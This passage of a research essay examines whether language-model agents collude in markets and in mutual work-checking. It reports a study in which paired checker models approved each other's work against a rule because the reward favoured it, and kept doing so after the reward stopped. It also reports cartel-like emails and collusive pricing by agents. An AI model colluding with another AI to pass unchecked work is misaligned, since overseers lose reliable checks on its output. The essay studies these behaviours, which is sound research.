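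Both explanations treat a model's tendency to collude as something it has before it enters the market. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) shows that a model can also acquire the tendency afterwards. Pairs of language models repeatedly checked each other's work. They were told not to approve work unless they had seen a complete record of it, but the record was always too long to send. The reward favoured approval, and many pairs began approving each other's work despite the rule.

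Cahyono then told such pairs that the reward had stopped. They kept approving each other's work in 56 percent of cases with one model, 97 percent with another and 100 percent with a third. Pairs that had never received a reward never did this, and neither did colluding pairs after Cahyono erased their memory. He selected pairs that had begun to collude fairly quickly, so the percentages may overstate how persistent the behaviour is in general.

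These agents had something like a habit, stored in the record of their past interactions. A purely calculating agent would have had no reason to keep approving the work once the reward stopped, and an agent with a built-in inclination to go easy on its partner should have approved it from the start. The habit carried over to new partners. When Cahyono replaced one agent in a pair after the reward had stopped, the remaining agent still approved the newcomer's work between 56 and 99 percent of the time, though the newcomer never approved its work in return. Q-learning programs, by contrast, mostly stopped colluding when researchers gave them new rivals.

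The task involved no prices, buyers or competing firms. Cahyono also tried two market versions, but new agents in them did not start out competing, so he could not tell whether colluding agents were continuing a learned behavior or just acting as any new agent would.

If market habits work similarly, a model's collusion score will depend on what happened earlier in the run and which agents it encountered. The vending emails are consistent with this. When an agent had recently received a misaligned email from a competitor, the odds that its next email to that competitor was misaligned were 65 percent higher. Li and colleagues cannot show that one email caused the other, but the association also held when they compared each agent only with itself. An honest model might therefore look collusive after a year of dealing with agents that organize cartels.

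### Scoring the same model twice

The direct test would be to measure prosociality and collusion in the same models and see whether the scores correlate. A search found no such study, though one may exist.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 appear in separate studies of cooperation and pricing. Sonnet cooperated about 70 percent of the time in Affonso's games, and two copies of it reached a Δ of 0.98 in Lee and Park's market. Haiku cooperated about 40 percent of the time and reached 0.37. Sonnet was both more cooperative and more collusive, as the disposition explanation predicts if we take cooperation as a rough stand-in for concern. But Sonnet is also the larger model, so the skill explanation predicts the same order. And with only two models, the two rankings would match by chance half the time.

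GPT-5 Nano was the least cooperative model in Affonso's games, but in Lee's same-model markets it charged the highest average price, so high that Δ was below zero. It therefore looks like the most collusive of Lee's models by price and the least collusive by Δ.

The same model can also score very differently in different experiments. Four copies of Haiku 4.5 reached a Δ of 0.79 in Lee's market, but three copies reached only 0.19 in Lee and Park's, even though fewer sellers should find it easier to collude. The two studies gave the sellers different instructions and different amounts of price history. Lee measured only the last 50 periods, while Lee and Park averaged over the whole run. The 0.60 gap between Haiku 4.5's two scores is about as large as the gaps between models that researchers hope to explain.

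Comparisons between models confound skill, training and habit because switching models changes all three at once. Sonnet differs from Haiku in size, and may also differ in how it learned to treat other people, how it reacts to talk of price wars and what price it tries first. Models may also vary in obedience. Patient sellers that Keppo and colleagues told not to collude charged 1.04, barely above their cost of 1 and 29 percent below the Nash price. Sellers that give up this much profit to follow an instruction may look competitive without being unskilled or unfriendly to rivals. The small DeepSeek model that Riemer and colleagues tested raised its price when given a similar instruction.

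Researchers could avoid most of these problems by testing a single model, varying both how much it reasons before setting each price and how much they tell it to value the rival's profit, as in the control suggested earlier. If skill drives collusion, the amount of reasoning should affect prices even among sellers told to ignore the rival's profit. If concern for the rival drives it, the instruction should matter more, including in an announced last round. Researchers would have to measure skill in each condition, because more reasoning may not mean more skill. On Vending-Bench, for example, Opus 4.8 did much better when Andon Labs lowered its reasoning setting from "Max" to "High".
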